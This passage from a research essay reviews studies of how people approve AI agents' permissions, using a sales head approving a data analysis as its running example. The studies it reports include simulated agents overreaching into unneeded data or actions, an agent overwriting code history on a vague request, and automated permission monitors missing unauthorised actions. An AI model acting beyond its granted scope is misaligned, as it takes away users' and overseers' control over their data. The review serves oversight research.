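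Permissions may be easier to predict for smaller pieces of work. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent had to decide whether evidence justified a reported change to a land boundary. It divided the job among three helper agents, which examined satellite images, survey measurements and the legal definition of the boundary. After training, the main agent gave each helper much less access, and the job still succeeded. This is a single illustrative case, but it makes sense that "check these measurements" is easier to match with permissions than the whole dispute. The renewals task is harder to divide because some of its pieces emerge only during the run.

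### Tasks whose wording is enough

For some tasks, software can derive more than a list of permissions from the wording. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that works out the exact operations a request implies. Under OAuth, a bank can ask its customer whether an agent may make transfers, but approval covers transfers of any amount to anyone. PAuth limits the agent to the transfer the customer described.

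Suppose the customer writes that if their Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. PAuth handles the request as follows.

1. The customer signs the text digitally so that the agent cannot alter it, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the text into a short program, which looks up the Citi balance, checks that it exceeds $1,000 and transfers a quarter of it to the card.
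3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that concerns Chase and turns it into a rule. The rule allows one kind of transfer, from the customer's account to the Citi card, for the balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies that it is $1,200 and signs the figure, so that Chase can later verify where it came from.
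5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the signed figure. Chase checks the signature, the recipient, the condition and the arithmetic, and makes the payment.

If the agent asks to transfer $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the customer before doing anything.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping. PAuth let all 100 run without further questions when the task descriptions were complete, but only 71 with the original wording. The researchers also sent 634 requests that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount, and PAuth stopped them all.

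The other 29 descriptions left something out or referred to information elsewhere. One told the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The researchers rewrote it to give her name, her email address and the two channels. They could do this because they knew the right answer, as the person making the request in an office usually would.

PAuth must be able to work out a procedure from the wording of the request before the agent starts, but it does not need to know every value in advance. In one test, the request specified where to find the Citi balance and what to do with it, so nobody had to give Chase the balance beforehand. In another, the customer asked the agent to refund $10 that a friend had just sent, and PAuth took the friend's account from the bank's list of transactions.

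The renewals request contains no such procedure. A language model could write one, perhaps a program that compares prices and contract lengths, but that would be one guess among many possible analyses. As soon as the agent tried to open a call transcript, it would depart from the program and PAuth would have to request approval. The program could instead let a language model choose the data, but PAuth treats any value a language model produces as unpredictable, so it would still have to request approval. Either way, the sales head would be back to approving the analysis one step at a time.

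Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. This is reasonable for a bank transfer, where the customer can clear up any doubt in a sentence. In an open-ended analysis, the customer can't supply the missing details, because they are what the agent is meant to find out.

### What a person knows that the wording omits

These experiments only partly support the argument about approvers. Noyan's fictional company copies its customer records from Salesforce, a sales system, into a data warehouse, and wants staff to query the copy. A request about customers may therefore need permission to read the database, even though its wording suggests Salesforce. The first version of the company's policy did not explain this, so some of the generated tasks called for Salesforce access. An employee who knew about the copy would have avoided the mistake,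 but that employee would more likely be a data engineer than the head of sales. Local knowledge therefore helps, but a business approver may not have the right kind.

When the reviewer and the model disagreed about which permissions a task needed, they were wrong about equally often, but when they disagreed about how sensitive the data was, the reviewer was right in 17 of 24 cases and the model in six. The sample is small, and the reviewer was an expert who may have favoured their own answers. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if people are better at judging what data means than at matching a request to technical permissions.

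An approver also has an easier job than Noyan's classifier in one respect, because they can accept or refuse a list that someone else has drawn up. It is unclear how much this helps, since GPT-4o only had to judge one proposed tool at a time in El Helou and colleagues' test and still refused many that the task needed. But an approver who is unsure can ask the requester what a permission is for, which none of the software in these prediction tests could do.

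The sales head can apply their knowledge of the business only if the request is specific enough. A request that lists "database read" gives them little reason to hesitate, but one that lists "absence records of account managers in the north-east" lets them see at once that the analysis involves their own staff, and they can ask whether it should.

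## What approvers without technical training catch and miss

A sales head who reads "absence records of account managers in the north-east" knows what those records are and whom they concern. But people can understand a request and still approve it without question, even when the task does not call for it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often this happens. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant for one day, which handled email and a calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and travel plans in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions or data access that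 the assigned task did not require.

Each request was a short, plain phrase, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", so participants did not have to guess what a label like "database read" covered. The tool's technical name appeared only if they clicked an icon.

### How much overreach people stopped

The participants worked under three designs. In the first, 34 people used per-action approval, allowing or denying each action as the assistant reached it. In the second, 44 people had help from a language model that had assessed each action beforehand. The model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.

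The remaining 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. A standing rule decides in advance about a whole class of actions. These participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. (Yan also built software that sorts real tools by their consequences, but fixed the classes in advance for the experiment.)

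The catch rate, the share of overreaching requests that people refused, was 59.6% under per-action approval, 53.9% under automated review and 39.6% under standing rules. Participants rarely blocked the assistant's legitimate work. Under per-action approval, 94% of necessary actions went ahead, compared with 97% under automated review.

Even the best of the three designs therefore let through two in five overreach actions. The result for automated review is more troubling than the figure alone indicates, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who reviewed them and approved nearly half. The instructions had told participants that the assistant would request approval only in uncertain cases. The model had the easier task, since it could refer anything doubtful, and three of the ten actions it referred were necessary.

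The table shows how many people approved each overreach action. The last column counts only participants whose own rule was "ask me first".

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
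| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |

The requests for bank transactions and private messages come closest to what a business approver faces, because they concern access to data. Under per-action approval, about a third of participants agreed to each, although none of the day's tasks needed either. The rest refused, so a plain description of the data seems to give people some basis for judging a request. No group in the experiment saw technical names, so it is unclear how much the plain wording helped.

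Approving these actions was not always a mistake. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport, but many travellers would be glad it did. Yan distinguishes what the task required from what the participant wanted, and the catch rate measures only the first. Leaving out the phone call raises the catch rate under per-action approval from 60% to 68%. Some participants may also have wanted the insurance. Since the simulation involved no real bank account, people may have granted access more freely than they would at home.

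### Rules that put off the decision

When setting standing rules, participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Standing rules had looked like the most promising design because people could decide calmly, before the assistant gave them a reason to say yes.

There were 245 overreach actions, seven for each of these 35 people. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "automatic" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants as requests, and they approved 133. The rules reduced interruptions from 18 to about 11. But when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, participants took 129 seconds on average, compared with 142 for per-action approval, a difference that could be due to chance.

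Private data is the clearest case. Both actions in that class were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't have known which requests would come, but most of the 23 then approved both.

Participants also sometimes contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should read private messages it had not been asked to touch. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later overreach requests matched something the same person had said an assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Yan could not tell why, and some participants may have had good reasons once they saw the particular case. Even so, a company that asks its managers what data they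 would never release should not assume they will refuse when a colleague's agent requests it.

### How firm the comparison is

Yan did not assign all the participants at random. The first 100 people to finish were randomly assigned, but only 16 of them remained in the standing-rules group after exclusions. Yan then recruited more people for that group alone, which brought it to 35. The later recruits might differ from the others in some way that affects how readily they approve requests.

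Yan repeated the analysis with only the randomly assigned participants to check whether the extra recruits explained the result. Standing rules still blocked less overreach than per-action approval, and the gap grew from 20 percentage points to 25, so the extra recruits do not explain it. One group had only 16 people, however, and the true gap could plausibly lie between 10 and 40 points. The evidence for a difference between standing rules and automated review is weaker, because the 14.5-point gap in the full sample was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

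The approval rates in the last column of the table should be compared with care, because the two groups were selected differently. Under per-action approval, everyone saw the assistant's request to read their bank transactions, and 12 of 34 people (35%) agreed. Under their own rules, only people who had chosen "ask" saw it, and 15 of 23 (65%) agreed. The 23 exclude the ten people most opposed to sharing private data, who had chosen "never". Leaving them out raises the approval rate, so the higher figure doesn't mean that writing rules made people more willing to agree.

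Counting all 35 people gives a fairer comparison. Fifteen approved the request and two had a rule that allowed it automatically, so the assistant read the bank transactions of 17 people, or 49%. It read the private messages of 19 people, or 54%. Both are still higher than the 35% under per-action approval, but the difference is less than half as large as the one in the table.

### Too much access and too little

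Yan's participants dealt with only two requests for data, whereas each participant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) answered 20 questions about which data an imaginary personal assistant they were training could share with a tool, such as a tax program or a travel-booking service. They could say yes or no for that occasion, or choose "always" or "never". The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid answers.

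In five of the 20 questions, the researchers added data that the tool did not need. Each question warned that the assistant might ask for too much, and participants had first answered questions about their own attitude to privacy, which also tends to make people more cautious.

The right choice was to share the data the tool needed and withhold the rest. No participant did this every time, and only 19% did it for at least nine in ten types of data. Most people made both kinds of error, since only 3% never shared unnecessary data and 9% never withheld necessary data. Sharing too much was more common.

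The mistakes depended heavily on how sensitive the data sounded. People withheld their social security number in 46% of cases, even though the researchers counted it as necessary for some tasks, but they shared the name of their Slack workspace unnecessarily in 89% of cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants were unsure whether the tool needed the workspace name. Judging data by how sensitive it sounds works poorly in business, where the risk often comes from dull-sounding tables, such as the one that assigns customers to account managers.

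People sometimes shared data even when they recognised that it was unnecessary. For some questions, participants had also picked out the data they thought the assistant would need. They shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the items were necessary, and 38% of the time when they correctly recognised them as unnecessary. Better knowledge of what a task needs would therefore help approvers considerably, but they would still allow a good deal of unnecessary access.

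Some of the refusals are easier to defend. People can legitimately choose to do without a service rather than hand over their own data, such as a passport number, and many of those who withheld financial details had told the researchers that they worried about financial privacy. But a sales head who withholds the contract records from the renewals analysis only makes the analysis fail.

### Why a predictable choice may still be a bad one

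Wu and colleagues tried to spare users these questions by predicting their answers. They combined a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with a technique from recommendation systems that looks for people who have made similar choices. The combined model predicted participants' "always" and "never" answers with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 69% for guessing "always" every time. The model's accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered only a quarter of the requests.

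The test counted the model's answer to each request as correct if it matched the participant's choice. If someone always shares their home address with a music service that doesn't need it, the model scores a point for predicting that they will share it again, but not for noticing that the service doesn't need it.

High accuracy may even be a sign of careless approval. Wu and colleagues found that the model did best with people whose choices varied little. Its accuracy was 98% for one participant who was almost perfectly consistent across subjects, and 49% for another whose choices varied widely. The easiest approver to predict is one who says yes to everything, though some consistent people have thought carefully about what they want. If a company trained such a model on its managers' past approvals, it would reproduce both their good and bad habits more quickly.

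Good predictions could still save people from answering the same question repeatedly. Wu and colleagues intend them for this purpose and propose leaving uncertain cases to the user. In a business, though, the approver's preference is only part of what matters, because the data usually concerns other people and the company has rules about its use.

### Checking a query without being able to write one

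An approver could look at more than a request for access. Software can translate a database query into plain steps, so that someone who does not know SQL can follow what it does. For the renewals task, one such translation might read:

1. Take the customers whose address is in the north-east.
2. Keep those whose contract ended last quarter.
3. Count how many of them signed a new contract within 30 days.
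4. Divide that number by the number of customers in step 2.

The sales head might object to step 3, because large customers often take two months to sign and the query would count them as lost. A database engineer might well miss that. But the sales head would not learn from these steps that the contracts table lists every amended contract twice, which would distort the result.

Most research on such explanations dates from 2023 and 2024. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets people correct a query by editing its explanation, then rewrites the SQL to match. In tests that included a study with 24 users, it outperformed several leading systems of the time.

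*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared several ways of helping people handle faulty queries. Explanations and worked examples were the most useful to people without expertise, though they helped users more with finding errors than with fixing them. That limitation matters less for approval, because an approver who finds an error can send the request back. Users at every level of expertise liked conversing with the system least.

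A plain-language explanation of a complicated query can become so long that it is hard to read, according to earlier research that *SQLucid* (2024) reviews. This problem grows with the size of the task. An open-ended analysis may run dozens of queries, and the agent may write many of them only after the approver has said yes.

These systems used language models that have since been replaced, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current systems perform. The way people read explanations has probably changed less. A bigger problem is that the studies tested whether people could tell if a query gave the right answer. An approver also has to decide whether a query should run at all, such as one that matches lost customers to their account managers' days of absence. A plain-language explanation of that query would at least mention the absences, but none of these experiments tested whether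 readers would object.

### Checking an analysis that someone else's AI has done

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study closer to an office setting. The researchers asked 22 people from a large software company to imagine an intern who had used an AI assistant to answer a question about data and was unsure of the result. The participants had to decide whether the answer was right. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and look through the data at each stage of the calculation.

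Ten of the 22 participants were program managers. More than half of the 22 had basic programming skills at most, and one had never written code. But all had experience analysing data, often in spreadsheets, so they were better prepared than many business approvers.

Most of the analyses contained subtle errors that the AI had actually made. When asked how many items bought in November had been returned, the AI counted every unit, although the purpose was to find out how many different products had come back. When asked for the best-rated Nivea products, it left out everything filed under "Nivea Men".

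Some participants caught errors with ordinary knowledge. One saw that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*, and another thought 2,800 flights in a day was too many. The sales head could spot a missing customer or an implausible number of renewals in the same way. People who did not know Python could often follow the steps if they knew another way of working with data, such as SQL. Those who could not follow the code were less confident, and some relied on the written explanation instead.

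Relying on the AI's account could also mislead people. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted the answer because it matched. This check could not have caught a mistake in the AI's reasoning, because the participant's expectation came from that same reasoning. A manager who approves a plan because it follows from the agent's own description of the problem would make a similar mistake.

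Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check analyses, so their study does not provide a catch rate. In 41 of 52 checks, participants began with what the AI had done, and they often turned to the data after noticing a possible problem. Participants found several errors because a value in a table looked odd. Someone who approves an analysis before it starts has no results to look at, and so lacks one of the most useful ways of noticing that something is wrong.

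### Checking a plan before it runs

Before the work begins, an approver can see the agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to supervise an AI agent on six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, making a credit card payment and booking a flight. The agent drew up a plan in numbered steps for each task. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could intervene during execution, some could do both and some neither.

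After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome. Between 75% and 97% judged the sound plans correctly, depending on the task and on what they could change, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed plans correctly. Averaged over all six tasks, participants were right about half the time, the same score they would have got by trusting every plan.

These figures somewhat understate how well people did. He et al. counted trust in a plan as misplaced if they had rated the plan less than perfect, even when the agent succeeded. The flawed plan for the credit card payment produced the right result in about two thirds to three quarters of runs, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome.

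The currency task is a clearer case. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped the second transaction. When people could not edit the plan, the agent never completed the task correctly, yet at least 80% of them trusted the plan. The plan's text included both transactions, so to see the problem, people had to remember from the introductory tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions.

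A sales head reviewing a plan for the renewals analysis would be in much the same position. The step "Compare lost customers with their support history and account manager" may sound complete and sensible, but they would have to know how the agent works to realise that it could open call transcripts and personnel records to do this.

Letting participants edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 who could, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly, and about one in eight of their runs then succeeded. But they also damaged sound plans, and on average the edited plans were a little worse than the originals. One participant admitted to mostly leaving the plans alone because they looked fine.

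People did better when they could react to something concrete. In a task to plan a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants could intervene at that point, the share of successful runs rose from around 5% to 22%. More than three quarters of runs still failed, partly because people did not compare the itinerary with the instructions.

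The agent in this study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already dated in 2025. A current model would write better plans and make fewer mistakes carrying them out. Approvers would then have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones may not be easier to spot. He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked, and newer models write at least as plausibly.

### Feeling in control

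Organisations often want approvers to feel in control of an agent, but that feeling is weak evidence that the approval step works. After the simulated day, Yan's participants rated how far they had felt in control, how well they understood what each decision allowed, and how unsure they had been about their choices. They felt highly in control in all three designs, and none of the ratings for standing rules differed reliably from those for the other two. Participants who had stopped 40% of the overreach felt about as much in control as those who had stopped 60%.

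Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, found a similar gap in data analysis. Eighteen people each tried three tools. One resembled ChatGPT and did the whole analysis at once. The other two broke the work into steps or phases and showed the AI's assumptions so that the user could change them. People felt considerably more in control with these two tools and said checking the work was easier, but they were no more successful at the tasks and no faster.

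In He and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, being able to edit the plans made people less confident in them, but no better at telling good plans from bad ones. Lower confidence might have been useful if people had doubted the bad plans more than the good ones.

One possible explanation for Yan's result is that people feel in control when they have the final say, which an "ask" rule gives them each time. But the rule blocks a request only if they refuse it, and they let through two thirds of the overreach requests that came back to them. A company that surveys its approvers could therefore find that they are comfortable with the process while most of the excessive access goes through.

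### From personal errands to a colleague's analysis

None of these studies tested business approvers who had to decide whether a colleague's open-ended analysis of company data should begin. Some of Yan's participants may have been managers, since the study excluded only software workers, but they were supervising personal errands. Wu and colleagues asked people about their own data. The professionals in Gu and colleagues' study worked with business questions, but they were checking finished analyses.

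A 60% catch rate for errands could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in an office. The sales head knows the staff, can ask the colleague why the analysis needs particular records, and may be held personally responsible for the decision. A participant paid $10 for a simulated day has much less reason to be careful.

Other differences make refusal harder at work. Participants in Yan's experiment lost nothing by saying no, while a sales head who refuses may delay a colleague's work and never find out why renewals fell. The data at work also belongs to other people, and an approver may guard it less closely than their own bank statements. No experiment described here compared how people treat their own data with how they treat other people's.

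The difference in tasks is the hardest to allow for. Yan could mark seven actions as overreach in advance because the day had fixed goals, and reading someone's private messages did not help them get to the airport. In the renewals analysis, the absence records might really explain why customers left, and reasonable managers could disagree about whether a useful answer justifies the intrusion on two employees. If a third of people accept a request for bank transactions that the task did not need, more would probably accept a request for absence records that comes with a good reason.

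## How the number and size of approvals affect attention

A sales head who gets one request a month for account managers' absence records can stop and think about it. If forty requests arrive every day and nearly all are harmless, the same person will probably start approving them after a glance. Psychologists call this habituation, a gradual decline in people's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, uses "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

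Managers can mistakenly approve a request because they don't understand it or because habituation has led them to stop reading. A clearer description may help a manager who doesn't know what a join is, but it will do little about habituation, which needs a different remedy.

### Competent people who stop looking

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents handled users' files, and counted excessive prompts separately from uninformative ones. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Baumer and colleagues likewise list the scale and frequency of access reviews as problems distinct from reviewers' lack of knowledge. Large organisations ask hundreds of managers to check hundreds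 of thousands of access rights, and may not finish one review before the next begins.

Software developers understand much of what a coding agent asks to do, so their lapses in review are harder to blame on ignorance. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action (such as running a command or opening a sensitive file) without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that chance could explain.

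Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval requests.

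In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Almost half said they read the requests carefully, but that may be an overestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Judges who review search warrants have legal training and the power to refuse. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, spent a median of three minutes on each review, and opened, reviewed and approved one in ten within a minute. The researchers concluded that judges had not read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions (KSL NewsRadio,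 2026). The police may also apply only when they have a strong case, which would make a high approval rate reasonable. Volume may not be why judges review applications quickly, but the study shows that legal training and the power to refuse do not guarantee a slow reading.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 reviewers of open-source software for seven months to see whether repetition changed their reviewing. They gave 11,429 verdicts on code that AI agents had submitted. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

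The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, since all the main agents received updates during the period. Workload may also explain the rise in approvals, because the median submission waited 13.5 hours for a review in the later period, compared with 3.9 hours in the earlier one. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers have to explain the changes they ask for, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as closely. Also, 28% of the reviewers became less approving.

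### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about approval prompts. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its users approved 97% of requests to perform a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably routine. If only three in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Finding out what reviewers miss requires planting requests that they should refuse.

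Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a language model instead of the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

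Anthropic's figures also show how far the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either a tester or the automated check could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone. The testers mostly refused commands that the check also blocked, and human review would add more if people noticed problems that the software missed.

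The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before their planted command appeared may have been quicker to click from the start.

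Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. Others may not have worried because they were in a test environment with no project to lose. A developer protecting a real database would probably be more careful.

The commands in the test were clearly dangerous, which would make them easier to catch than a typical bad request at work. A request for absence records is at worst somewhat excessive and may come with a plausible reason. But a sales head would read that request in plain words, while the testers were reading computer commands. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a business approver would do, though the fall during a session is a warning for anyone who answers a long series of requests.

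Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Busy managers could similarly avoid approval requests by telling the IT department to approve anything from a particular team.

### Forty requests a day

Suppose the sales head handles approvals for several teams and receives 40 requests a day. At three minutes each, the median for the Utah judges, reviewing them takes two hours. Suppose also that the sales head ought to refuse five requests in every hundred. At the testers' catch rate, the number refused would be:

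5 × 0.136 = 0.68

So the sales head would spend five hours on a hundred requests and, on average, stop fewer than one of the five bad ones. Each catch would take more than seven hours of work. In a five-day week, about ten bad requests would arrive, and the sales head would approve eight or nine of them.

The catch rate in this example comes from a coding test, and the share of bad requests is invented. Yan measured a catch rate of roughly 60% for non-technical users under per-action approval, and at that rate the sales head would stop three of the five bad requests. The assumed three minutes per request doesn't fit that rate well, because someone who really spent that long would probably catch more than the testers did. But few managers can spare two hours a day for this. Spending 30 seconds per request would cut the total to 20 minutes, but would probably lower the catch rate too.

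### Asking less often about more

One way to reduce the load is to combine many small requests into a few large ones. The sales head could then spend 15 minutes on each of eight requests in the same two hours. The higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage more with larger proposals, perhaps because they are still thinking about what they want when a plan arrives.

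A higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands does not show that developers judge plans more accurately. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another method, or because it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. In He and colleagues' experiment, most people trusted flawed plans, so a company should not take frequent rejections as proof that approvers are finding scope problems.

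Mistakes also do more harm when approvals are larger. If each of the eight requests covers five of the original ones, one careless approval allows all five. In a plan with thirty steps, the mention of absence records might take up half a line.

What approvers are shown may matter as much as the size of the approval. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what an agent has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including access to personal or customer data. Careful people may both inspect diffs and scrutinise requests, but a diff gives them something definite to check. A data analysis has no obvious equivalent before it starts, because nothing has changed yet.

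*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, along with batch review and help from AI. In the renewals task, the agent could read contracts and payment records without interrupting anyone, then stop for approval before opening staff files. The sales head would then have perhaps two or three decisions to make, each about something they can recognise.

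### Replacing most prompts with automated review

Anthropic concluded that software should take over most of these decisions. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic designed the check to ignore the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead to a bad decision. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

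Evidence from real use is consistent with the tester study. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. A language model graded the sessions, and people who had turned on auto mode may have been doing different work, so the difference in how actions were checked may not explain the whole gap.

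In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the software let through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would help even when both the person and the software miss something.

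Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. In its earlier post, it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

That post also reports that the check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code, the software treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a version tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6, before the August changes, missed 81% of unauthorised actions in a stress test built around ambiguous requests. They do not consider this rate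 comparable with ordinary use.

The renewals task is ambiguous in the same way, so software would have to guess whether it covers absence records. The first version of auto mode also let the agent read and search files without a check, because reading changes nothing. This works better for programming, where the worst accidents delete or publish something, than for data analysis, where combining records can do harm. Anthropic has since added rules about where confidential information may be accessed and shared. These could stop the agent from putting customers' names into a web search, but someone would still have to decide whether the task covers absence records.

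### Supporting the people who still approve

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers and employers have neglected what people need to oversee agents well. Their central claim is that overseeing AI weakens the abilities the job requires. People who leave the work to a machine get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning results, so they are poorly prepared when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

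They add that approver fatigue could also make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired approvers will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, which would make problems even harder for later approvers to notice.

A sales head who never wrote queries has no such skill to lose. But if agents take over all the analysis, the sales head may talk to account managers less and know less about why customers leave, which is the knowledge that made their approval useful.

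Mitchell and colleagues want software to make approvers think at the right moments. It could prompt them to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as what the approval assumes. It could also group related actions for review and handle checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. Employers should also not let people approve work if they benefit from the result.

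Some of the proposals would measure attention directly. An employer could plant known errors to see whether approvers notice them, or check whether review times get shorter while approval rates stay the same. The paper warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. They agree that explanations help, but do not expect better ones to solve the problem, because people often do not read them closely and an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

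The paper gathers proposals from decades of research on automation, but does not test them together on people who approve agents' work. Anthropic's tester study suggests that even a break that fully restored attention would only bring the testers back to catching about one dangerous command in six. Questions that force people to think might do more, but one extra minute on each of 40 daily requests would add 40 minutes to a load that is already too heavy. An organisation would have to cut the number of requests first.

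### The choices that products offer

Current products often make it hard to combine selective human approval with automated review. Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and review by a language model whose decisions they could barely see or control.

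ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, let users turn automated review on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.

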